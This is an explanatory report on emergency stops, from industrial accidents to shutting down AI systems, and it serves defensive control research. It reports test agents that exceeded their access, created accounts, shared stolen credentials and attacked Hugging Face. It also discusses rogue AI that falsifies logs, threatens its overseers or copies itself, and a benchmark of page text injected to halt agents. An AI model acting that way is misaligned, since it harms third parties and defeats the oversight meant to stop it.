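| Salem 1 | Operators | Operators | A delayed start-up | 25 seconds | Operators tripped the reactor by hand |
| Chernobyl | Nobody, as far as records show | Operators | An abandoned test | Unknown | The button probably set off the power surge |
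| Piper Alpha | Managers of two nearby platforms | Each manager, for his own platform | Lost oil production | 15 minutes | Both kept pumping; 167 died |
| Deepwater Horizon | Crew, from odd pressure readings | Drillers and bridge | Lost time or costly repairs | 40 minutes | The well blew out; 11 died |
| Knight Capital | Staff watching positions | Technicians | Lost business | 45 minutes | The firm lost over $460 million |
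| Lion Air 610 | Pilots, who did not identify the fault | Pilots | Loss of electric trim | 11 minutes | Pilots did not use the switches; 189 died |
| Ethiopian 302 | Pilots | Pilots | Loss of electric trim | 6 minutes | Pilots used the switches, then restored power; 157 died |
| La Porte | Control room operator, who misread the alarms | Plant staff | A delayed restart | 10 to 22 minutes | Staff opened drain valves; four died |
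| Lac-Mégantic | Firefighters and railway staff, who saw only the fire | Anyone who could set hand brakes | A late morning train | 1 hour | The train ran away; 47 died |
| Uber | The car's sensors | Software or driver | A possible rear-end crash | 5.6 seconds | The software delayed braking; one died |
| Cruise | The software, which misjudged the impact | Software or remote staff | A blocked lane | Under a second | The car stopped, then dragged a woman |
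| OpenAI's test agents | On-call staff | OpenAI | Interrupted tests | 2 weeks | Testing continued; agents attacked Hugging Face |

More time did not reliably lead to a stop. Salem's operators took 25 seconds to stop the reactor, while OpenAI had two weeks between its first security alert and the attack.

The failures fall into six groups, and several accidents belong in more than one:

| Why the stop failed | Clearest case | Also contributed to |
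|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognised the danger | La Porte | Lion Air 610, Deepwater Horizon, Lac-Mégantic, OpenAI |
| Nobody was sure who should order a stop | Piper Alpha's neighbours | Deepwater Horizon |
| Stopping seemed too costly | Uber's delayed braking | Lac-Mégantic |
| Somebody had disabled a safeguard | Piper Alpha's fire pumps | Deepwater Horizon, Uber, La Porte |
| The stop was defective | Salem | Deepwater Horizon, Lac-Mégantic |
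| Stopping did harm | Chernobyl | Lac-Mégantic |

If an accident had several of these causes, removing one might not have prevented it. On the Deepwater Horizon, a clear chain of command would not have helped if the explosions had already cut the cables to the seabed. The Cruise and Ethiopian 302 cases fit none of the groups well. Cruise's car stopped but then moved again, and the Ethiopian crew's switches worked but left the aircraft trimmed nose-down.

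No single explanation covers all the cases. Neither the expense of stopping nor unclear authority explains why nobody pressed the button at Davis station. Unclear authority does not explain Knight either, because its technicians were free to disconnect their own program. Poor understanding is a better explanation, but Salem's operators shut the reactor down without understanding their trip signals. Pressing the button at Chernobyl and shutting down the engine at Lac-Mégantic made matters worse, so these cases count against the simple advice to stop sooner.

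These cases also cannot show which failure is most common. Nearly all of them ended badly, and a stop that works in time rarely leads to a public inquiry.

### When a stop is worth its cost

A simple rule shows how sure somebody needs to be before stopping. Let C be the cost of stopping, which the operator pays whether or not the danger is real, and let H be the harm that stopping averts if it is. If p is the probability that the danger is real, stopping is worth it when:

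p × H > C, or p > C / H

Knight lost about $460 million. Assuming that disconnecting its program would have cost $5 million in lost business, doing so was justified if staff thought there was more than a 5 / 460 chance, or about 1.1%, that the program was out of control. They did not need to know what was wrong with it.

Checking first can still make sense if the check is quick. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, and disconnecting would cost $5 million. Suppose a one-minute check would settle the matter. Checking first would then cost $15 million if the fault was real, or p × $15 million on average, where p is the probability of a real fault. This is cheaper than stopping at once when p is below one third. For a ten-minute check, p has to be below about 5%.

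The rule assumes that the stop works. If it works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2.2%. C must include any damage the stop itself may do, so the rule would have misled an operator at Chernobyl who did not know about the rods. H is hard to express in money when lives are at stake, but at Davis station C was so small that any reasonable value for a life gives the same answer.

### When the operator pays for a false stop

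The person at the button seldom bears all of C and H. Say that an employee loses B, in bonus or reputation, for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary, and loses L if the danger was real and nobody stopped. A justified stop costs the employee nothing. An employee who considers only these personal losses will stop when:

p × L > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + L)

| Loss from a false stop (B) | Loss from a missed danger (L) | How sure the employee must be |
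|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $910,000 | 1.1% |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| $10,000 | $2,500 | 80% |
| $10,000 | $0 | Never stops |

This employee will stop at 1.1%, the threshold that is best for everyone together, only if a missed danger hurts them about 91 times as much as a false stop. When the harm falls mostly on other people, the employee may wait until the danger is almost certain. Forgiving every false stop makes B zero, which gives the employee a reason to stop on the slightest suspicion. Stopping that readily is fine for an escalator but wasteful when each stop costs $5 million.

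Many companies give all employees stop-work authority, the right to halt any job that looks dangerous. In a survey cited in Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, many employees feared retaliation for using this authority. A safety specialist quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources managers, said the reasons workers give for holding back include being new to the job or the crew, intimidation, and pressure from colleagues.

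This explanation fits pilots poorly. They share the harm from a bad landing, and few of those who continued an unstable approach blamed company pressure, yet pilots seldom abandon the landing and go around. Most of them probably think, usually correctly, that the danger is small.

### Alarms that are nearly always wrong

The decision rule needs a value for p, and an alarm often supplies a much lower one than people expect. Take a monitor that catches 99% of dangerous runs of some automated system and wrongly flags only 0.1% of safe ones. If one run in 100,000 is dangerous, ten million runs produce these results:

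| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous runs | 99 | 1 |
| 9,999,900 safe runs | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 |

Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms are correct, or about one in a hundred. The monitor is rarely wrong about a given run, but there are so many safe runs that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

Whether to stop at such an alarm depends on the cost. A single alarm has a 0.98% chance of being real, just under the 1.1% threshold in the Knight example, so a quick check would be better than an immediate stop. If pausing a run cost $1,000 and could avert $1 million of harm, the threshold would be 0.1%. Staff should then pause at every alarm, even though 99 in 100 would be false.

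Catching every dangerous run would add only one correct alarm. Cutting false alarms by 90% would help much more, making about one alarm in eleven correct. A second check of the flagged runs, with the same error rates, would leave 98 dangerous runs and about ten safe ones, so roughly nine in ten remaining alarms would be correct. This works only if the two checks make errors for different reasons.

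People who answer such alarms also learn to expect false ones. After answering 50, a person has about a 60% chance of never having seen a real one.

### The misread alarms at La Porte

The alarms at La Porte were a different problem because they detected real gas. The plant made insecticide from methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical that smells of rotten cabbage. *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019), the US Chemical Safety Board's report, traces the trouble to an interlock, a device that should have kept a water valve closed. Workers had bypassed it for maintenance that spring and never restored it. In November, water diluted a raw material and forced the unit to shut down. During the shutdown, water also got into the methyl mercaptan pipe, where it formed an ice-like plug in the cold.

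Workers ran hot water over the pipe to melt the plug. Heated methyl mercaptan expands, so they opened valves to let it escape into the waste gas pipes. Small leaks during this work set off 32 gas alarms in the 17 hours before the accident. Some staff attributed the alarms to the repair work and did not treat them as an emergency. They also smelled the chemical every day without falling ill, because people can smell it at a five-thousandth of the legal exposure limit.

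Early on 15 November the plug melted and liquid methyl mercaptan flowed into the waste gas pipes. When the pressure alarms began at 2:51 a.m., the operators went to drain the pipes, thinking they held the usual condensed water. Somebody, probably the shift supervisor, opened the drain valves between 3:01 and 3:13 and released the chemical inside the building.

Three gas detectors triggered alarms in the control room between 3:24 and 3:26. The operator there acknowledged them but was concentrating so hard on the pressure that he later did not remember doing so. The building itself had no automatic sirens or warning lights. When a colleague radioed for help at about 3:30, three operators ran in without breathing equipment, and one died. His brother followed with escape respirators, but the gas overcame him before he could connect his own air supply. The supervisor and the colleague who had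 radioed for help also died.

The control room took about 40 minutes to realise how serious the release was. Staff switched off the pump feeding it at 6:02 and closed the storage tank's emergency valve at 10:07, seven hours after the release began. Switching off the pump at the first pressure alarm might not have saved the supervisor, because liquid was already in the pipes, but it would have reduced the amount of gas the rescuers encountered.

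The gas alarms had so often correctly detected gas without harm following that staff stopped associating them with danger, so reducing false alarms would not have solved this problem. Comparing different instruments would have helped more. Together, the rising pressure, the sounding gas detectors and the falling level in the storage tank pointed to a large leak, but CSB found that nobody analysed the tank data until hours into the response.

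The plant's bonus scheme may also have discouraged workers from reporting injuries and near misses, which could have hidden earlier warnings. However, the misreading that night is enough to explain the delay.

### What stopped AI systems, and what was missing

Perez studied a much larger set of cases, AI incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He took 1,480 incidents from the May 2026 version and used 80 of them to develop his classification rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the other 1,400. For each incident, they read a summary and up to eight reports, then recorded what had stopped the system and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled some of their disagreements himself and resolved the rest with rules he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to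 the harm, which left 1,213.

In 972 of the 1,213 cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Automatic cutoffs, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

A stop was available but unused in 340 of the 972 incidents. In the other 632 it was possible in principle, but somebody would first have had to create the legal authority or build the technology. These are the figures by type of harm:

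| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Authority was missing in the case of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution was responsible for suspending it. Technology was missing in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky. Among agents and other highly autonomous systems, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in five. Most of these systems were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents.

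The 80% figure partly reflects how Perez defined a stop. A security robot hit a small child in a Californian shopping centre in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The centre withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counted no stop, because the harm was already complete. Yet he did count Uber's suspension of testing after Elaine Herzberg's death, although the two cases look similar. The database also contains few quietly prevented harms, so 80% is not the failure rate of AI emergency stops in general.

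The split between missing authority and missing technology is less certain. Perez's rules automatically classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 missing-authority cases. If those 249 were counted as missing technology instead, the missing-authority share would fall from 80% to about 41%. The contrast with physical harm would shrink but probably not disappear.

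Language models classified every incident by the same rules and gave a reason for each decision that others can check. But the two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of incidents. Adjusted for chance, their agreement was 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. In 273 of the 972 incidents, they disagreed over whether a stop was unused or did not exist, which is the most important distinction here. Perez also reviewed 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five. The finding that most incidents involved no stop is more reliable, since this was true of 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically.

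### Toyota's cord and stop-work rules

In some workplaces, people often stop work. Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled a cord above the production line 2,000 times a week, according to the 2007 BBC News article *The triumph of lean production*. Workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week.

Most pulls do not stop the line. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) explains that a pull calls a team leader while the car keeps moving. If the problem is not fixed before the car reaches a fixed point, the line stops by default. The worker therefore does not have to decide whether a fault justifies halting the factory, and a mistaken pull causes very little disruption.

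The cord alone is evidently not enough. Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before its plant opened and had created team leaders to answer the calls, according to Lean Blog's *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026). The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers, which is plausible but hard to establish from two factories, one of them new. The counts are also unreliable. Gemba Academy, a training company, citing a Toyota virtual tour, puts the figure at 5,000 pulls a day at the same Kentucky plant, more than ten times the BBC's number. The cord is also mainly for catching faults in cars, so even an accurate count would be weak evidence of how workers respond to danger.

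The evidence for stop-work rules is even weaker. In IRMI's *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect*, a safety manager credits such a policy for his company's better safety record. The company may have changed other things at the same time, and managers whose policies achieved nothing are less likely to talk about them.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports a three-month study of a water company. The lead researcher went out with six repair crews to watch when they stopped work, and found that they stopped often. Workers who were alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs to another crew, usually because the job needed more people, different tools or more time than was left in the shift. They did not have to justify the decision, and nobody thought it unusual.

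Formal rules had much less effect. Five of the six crews said their safety checklists contained items that were impossible to follow. Stopping would not have helped, because the next crew would have faced the same conditions. The researcher saw only one job stopped over a checklist requirement. It was a repair beside a railway that needed a lookout for trains, and the worker had remembered the rule without opening the checklist. Havinga and colleagues concluded that companies should give crews another way to get the job done that they can arrange themselves, instead of relying on policies and assertiveness training. They note that such training has made people more willing to challenge superiors in exercises, but that the wider aviation programmes that include it have not been shown to improve safety.

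The study covered one company and did not measure accidents. It also counted every handover as a stop, including many unrelated to danger. The crews stopped easily because somebody else could finish the work later. When a job was urgent and no other crew was free, they carried on.

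## How to build a reliable shutdown for AI systems

An AI system is easier to shut down if the people who rely on it have another way to get their work done. Its designers therefore need to decide what should happen after a shutdown before they decide how to trigger one.

### What has to end

Because switching off an AI agent's servers does not end everything it has set in motion, the designer has to list what else must end, and how:

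| What may remain | How to end it | A precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Other running copies and saved versions | Keep a current list of every copy and where it runs | OpenAI found a version still in use ten days after it began stopping the test runs |
| Jobs scheduled on other machines | Have each machine's owner cancel them | Two platforms kept pumping oil after Piper Alpha caught fire |
| Passwords and accounts, including any the agent created | Cancel them and issue new ones | OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
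| Orders and payments already sent | Recall or reverse them where possible | Knight still held $6.65 billion of unwanted positions when the orders stopped |

Blocking the agent's tools and accounts first can end most of the harm within seconds. Staff can then save the records they need to find the cause, and shut down the servers afterward. A category 1 stop similarly brakes a machine before cutting its power. If the agent might be able to interfere with the shutdown, it is safer to block its access and shut down the servers at the same time, even if some evidence is lost.

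Services that depend on an AI system need a fallback for when it is shut down. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that American hospital groups now design an AI tool's kill switch before they launch the tool. A hospital that uses AI to draft notes can go back to typing them. A hospital that uses it to decide which scans doctors should read first needs staff who can still make that decision, and a list of waiting patients stored outside the tool.

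McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. Many of them would need their fallback at the same time, just as driverless taxis all requested help at once during San Francisco's power cut. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, customers could switch to the company's older models. They could not have done so if the order had covered the whole company or a data centre that ran both Fable 5 and the older models, so an essential service needs a fallback from a different supplier on different servers.

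### Where to act

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe several "intervention levels" at which somebody could halt an AI system. Each has an owner with technical control, who may not be the model's developer, and each allows both narrow and broad actions. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arrange similar measures as a ladder, with the electricity grid as the last rung. This table combines examples from both with the likely side effects:

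| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who controls it | Side effects of the broad action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | End one session | Close a company's whole account | The company or its software supplier | All of that company's agents stop |
| Model | Stop one agent | Withdraw the model from everyone | Usually the developer | Every customer loses the service |
| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses | Cloud and internet providers | Unrelated services go offline |
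| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Shut down a data centre | Data centre operator | Other customers lose their servers |
| Electricity | Cut power to one site | Cut power to an area | Utility or grid operator | Homes and hospitals may lose power |

Products for the narrowest actions already exist. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. According to Axios, it works by blocking the credentials the agent needs, and the company says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That claim is plausible for credentials the product manages but less so for any the agent has found or created elsewhere, which is why Colgan and colleagues expect this kind of stop to fail against some rogue agents.

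Cutting the electricity may not shut down an AI system quickly. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. They also conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly. If a company refused to act, the realistic route would be a court order, which takes time.

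Abrupt disconnection can also affect the grid. When one data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid serving 67 million customers, lights flickered in homes from Washington DC to Chicago, 404 Media reported. If there is time, a planned shutdown could avoid this by halting the computing in stages.

The best level depends on the incident. A provider can block a criminal who is misusing a commercial model by closing one account, while stopping an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several companies to act together. Feldgoise and colleagues add that officials need a way to verify that the measure worked. Before an emergency, officials can list the people responsible for each measure and how to contact them. Hugging Face could not have used such a list to identify whose agents were attacking it, but cloud companies and AI developers could at least agree on whom to contact once they trace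 an attack to one another's servers.

### A stop command or a keep-alive signal

A stop command has to reach every copy of the system. On the Deepwater Horizon, the explosions had probably destroyed the cables to the blowout preventer by the time the supervisor pressed the emergency disconnect button. If each copy of an AI system runs only while it receives a keep-alive signal, a broken connection makes it stop.

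Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute to keep running. A shorter interval stops chips sooner but makes mistaken shutdowns more likely. Once the authorities stopped sending the message, a chip could run for up to a minute, compared with up to a day under a daily licence. But if the service that sends the message failed ten times a year, for five minutes each time, the one-minute requirement would halt every chip ten times. Chips with a daily licence could keep running through those failures if they renewed it early enough.

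The renewal interval can vary by use. A company could require frequent renewal for tests of a model's hacking ability, where a needless halt does little harm, and allow longer intervals for a model that hospitals rely on.

### Stops built into chips

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a keep-alive system inside the chip. A stop command would be unreliable, Petrie argues, because the chips may be in unknown places, shielded from signals and disconnected from the internet. The design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Every block performs some simple but essential task, such as routing data, and works only while it has permission:

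1. The block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner would probably pass on to an authorising body.
3. If that body approves, it returns a digitally signed licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left.

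The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The chip can check a signature but does not store the secret key for making one, so taking the chip apart would not reveal the key. To run an unlicensed chip, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Even 10,000 blocks would add only about 0.5% to the transistor count of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

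The large number of blocks makes a missed stop unlikely but could cause many false stops. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one in 100,000 chance per year of locking by mistake, and one locked block ruined the chip's calculations, about a tenth of all chips would fail each year. Designers could let a chip work around a few faulty blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer blocks to defeat.

Petrie also warns that someone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence and storing backups of the key in different places. An attacker might also break the cryptography or plant a flaw during manufacturing, so the proposal includes several types of block, some without any cryptography, and inspections of finished chips. Licences would last for days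 so that chips keep working through network failures, but this means that withholding new ones would be much too slow to stop an attack that unfolds in hours.

A chip-level stop also halts everything on the chip, whichever model or customer is using it. It would be more useful against stolen chips or a secret data centre than against a single misbehaving agent.

Existing chips would not have these blocks. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) had proposed a licence check in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Some chips already on the market might be able to support it within a year, but someone with physical access could tamper with it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) gave chip-level controls their lowest rating for technological readiness, which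 meant there were no working prototypes. They saw no technological obstacle to controls on whole data centres.

### Keeping the stop out of the system's reach

An AI developer can separate the shutdown system from the agents, as process plants do with their safety controllers, by giving it its own accounts, network and logs that the agents cannot use. The emergency team also needs a separate way to communicate. According to OpenAI, the agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained working credentials for its internal messaging platform, and they might have been able to read the responders' plans if the responders had discussed them there.

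People are also part of the shutdown system. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI might falsify the monitoring data, or persuade or threaten the people who would order a shutdown. Such an AI could make several safeguards fail at once.

Outside testing can find some of the gaps. Axios reported that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

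When somebody else's agent attacks a website, the site's owner cannot access the agent's servers or accounts but does control what the agent reads there. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) introduced KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures whether text on a web page can halt such an agent. They gave agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal data, and placed one of four kinds of text on the second page each agent visited. They also ran agents on 250 harmless tasks to see whether the text would stop those too.

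| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted on reading it | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 79% |
| A message refined by repeated trials | 47% | 22% |
| A direct order to stop | 46% | 1% |
| A legal warning | 23% | 2% |
| A string of characters optimised by computer | 4% | 48% |

The halt rates are averages over several models and exclude runs in which the agent refused before reaching the text. The figures for harmless tasks come from GPT-5.2 alone. In the best combination of model and text, 98% of harmful runs halted, but Gemma 4 averaged only 9%. Agents instructed to ignore such messages were much harder to stop. The refined message halted about 16% of their runs, and the direct order about 8%.

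A site that used any of the three more effective texts would also turn away most legitimate agents. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where an agent could do serious damage, such as on payment pages. Even there, it would work only on agents that respond to it, so it is closer to a notice asking intruders to leave than to an emergency stop.

The benchmark covers only web agents, and Lee and colleagues ran each combination once. They made sure the agents saw the text, but a real attacker's agent might not see it. They did not test shutdowns by the company running the model.

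### Triggers, authority and the default

Crews on the platforms near Piper Alpha waited for an order to shut down, and Knight's technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect their program. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. A useful policy names observable triggers, such as an agent reaching the internet from an isolated test, using credentials nobody gave it, or disabling a monitoring system. Responders then only need to confirm that the event happened, without having to work out what the agent intended.

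The evidence required should depend on the cost of the stop. For an incident that could cause $50 million of damage, dividing cost by harm as before gives these thresholds:

| Stop | Assumed cost | Stop if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | $1,000 | 0.002% |
| Halt all tests of one type | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Withdraw a public model | $10 million | 20% |

A computer can reasonably pause one agent without asking anyone. The person on call should be able to halt a whole type of test without a manager's approval. Withdrawing a public model justifies a quick consultation, provided it has a deadline and somebody has the final say.

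These thresholds assume that each stop would prevent the full harm. Pausing one agent may achieve little if hundreds are cooperating, as they were in July. The policy can allow for this by moving to the next level automatically if the activity continues after a narrow stop.

A reliable shutdown procedure also needs a default action for when nobody responds, such as the automatic termination that OpenAI is developing. The same default could apply when staff respond but cannot agree, because they can usually resume a paused system later but cannot undo some kinds of damage.

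### The time budget

A stop prevents irreversible harm only if:

detection + decision + execution < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose the monitor notices the first sign of trouble immediately but takes 30 minutes to alert anyone. Staff then spend 30 minutes reviewing the alert, as OpenAI's new procedure allows, and 15 minutes carrying out the stop. The total is 75 minutes. The record of the attack on Hugging Face shows what that would have prevented, if the monitor had missed everything before the sign in the first column:

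| First sign (UTC) | Harm | Time available | A 75-minute stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 03:12: agents prepare an attack on a server | 04:38: the server discloses secrets | 86 minutes | In time, by 11 minutes |
| 11 July, 04:38: the server discloses secrets | 05:04: agents share live credentials with one another | 26 minutes | Too late |
| 11 July, 15:31: agents prepare a second kind of attack | 16:07: they run commands on a server | 36 minutes | Too late |
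| 12 July, 22:59: agents enter the company's private network | 13 July, 00:50: they download source code | 111 minutes | In time, by 36 minutes |

The 15 minutes for execution is optimistic. On 19 July, OpenAI needed more than five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the runs, which would have been too late in all four cases. The alert and review take an hour, which leaves at most 26 minutes for execution in the first case and 51 in the last.

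Detecting an earlier warning sign would help more than carrying out the shutdown faster. The agents had regained internet access on 8 July, three days before the first secrets leaked. If that had triggered the alert, even a slow response would have come in time to prevent the leaks.

Staff can also pause the agents first and review afterwards, which removes the 30-minute review from the response time. The remaining 45 minutes would still be too long for the second and third cases. A monitor that raised the alarm within five minutes and paused the agents automatically would have stopped them in time in all four cases.

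Some harms happen too fast for human review. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so a similar fault could cost $750 million in 75 minutes. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy one terabyte of model weights in about 13 minutes. An automatic block on the action itself might be fast enough, like the one Anthropic uses for attempts to escape a test environment.

Slowing the harm is another option. If the company limited outgoing data to 1 gigabit per second, the same theft would take about two hours and 13 minutes, which is long enough to complete the 75-minute stop. Limits on spending, on the number of agents and on how many accounts one agent may open also give people more time to act.

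### Testing by drill

OpenAI could have learned how long it took to halt a type of test by trying to halt one before July. In a realistic drill, staff would stop a harmless run without advance warning, preferably on a weekend, and measure the time until the last copy ended. The organisers could start a copy that is not on the official list to see whether anyone notices it. They could also declare the usual messaging system or an administrator's account unavailable.

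*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of exercise, which RAND researchers ran four times. Participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents and recommended what the president should do. Such exercises can reveal disagreements over authority, but they cannot show whether a cloud company can find and halt the right servers.

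A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. If twelve monthly drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, at a 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. Companies can run that many automated tests of the technical parts, such as cancelling a credential or stopping a server, and reserve full drills for testing people and communication.

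The automated tests have to resemble a real emergency. Salem's breakers passed their tests days before they failed, and a shutdown tool that reliably stops one agent may fail when it has to stop 1,200 at once. Real pauses are useful tests too, if staff check afterwards whether each part worked and how long it took.

### Conditions for restart

An AI developer has to examine a model's behaviour as well as the weakness it exploited, because rebuilding a server, as OpenAI did in July, does not change what the model has learned. At Salem, by contrast, replacing the worn breakers would have removed the fault.

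Before restarting the system, staff should at least be able to explain what happened, have closed the route the system used, and have tested the shutdown again. They should also look for the same behaviour in related models, which may share its training. Sometimes nobody will find the cause. The developer could then restart the system with fewer tools, no internet access and closer monitoring, or retire the model.

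Restarting in stages limits the damage if the explanation for the fault is wrong. The Stack reported that after its two-week training pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs and tests to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards.

Anyone should be able to order a stop easily, but the decision to restart should be slower, because by then the emergency is over and there is time to examine the evidence. The person who approves the restart should not be in charge of the project that is waiting for it.

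### Copies beyond reach

All of this assumes that somebody controls the computers the system runs on. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that a local kill switch is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable, but that stopping an AI system worldwide would be almost impossible. He thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

Unplugging a cable is easy, but OpenAI's staff spent much of an afternoon finding out which one to unplug. Other cases fall between the local and the global. Colgan and colleagues imagine an agent that a medium-sized firm has adapted from a licensed model and runs in a rented data centre. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations while sending the firm false logs, so the firm does not know that anything is wrong. The model's developer has no control over this version. The hardware is in a known place, but stopping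 the agent could require a court order.

If the agent can copy itself to other computers, defenders have to find more than one location. Suppose there are 100 copies, each makes one more every day, and defenders then remove a fixed share of the total. Removing 40% leaves 120 copies after the first day. Removing 60% leaves 80, and at that rate it takes about three weeks to reach the last copy. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that moves faster than people can find it and order a shutdown.

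Slowing an AI agent's spread can matter as much as removing its copies. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies and online payment services check that their customers are real people or firms, which would make it harder for an agent to rent computers. They consider it fairly straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could stop one that had spread across personal computers.

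Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three last resorts that the United States might use alone against a rogue AI that threatened humanity:

| Option | Main difficulties |
|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses might damage electronics | Buildings shield many computers, the power grid would suffer, and other countries might respond with nuclear weapons |
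| Shutting down the internet | It has many alternative routes, and essential services depend on it |
| Releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one | The technology is speculative, and the hunters could also escape control |

The first option would take roughly 150 explosions to expose a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse. Vermeer concluded that none of the three options was likely to be reliable and that prevention was therefore of the highest importance. The analysis did not cover more local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, so it is not evidence against them.

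Developers cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Authorities could still close accounts, block network connections or shut down particular servers, but they would have to do so separately for each user. Developers therefore have to test for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights, and allow for the chance that users will later modify the model.

Companies that can stop their systems may still hesitate if competitors keep running theirs. Narrow stops and tested restart procedures make each halt less disruptive, but they do not help much when a company should withdraw a profitable model for months. That calls for a rule that also binds competitors, and applying it across borders would require international agreement. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, which proposed a licensing system for AI chips in 2024, acknowledged that countries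 would have to coordinate to build the system into every advanced chip.
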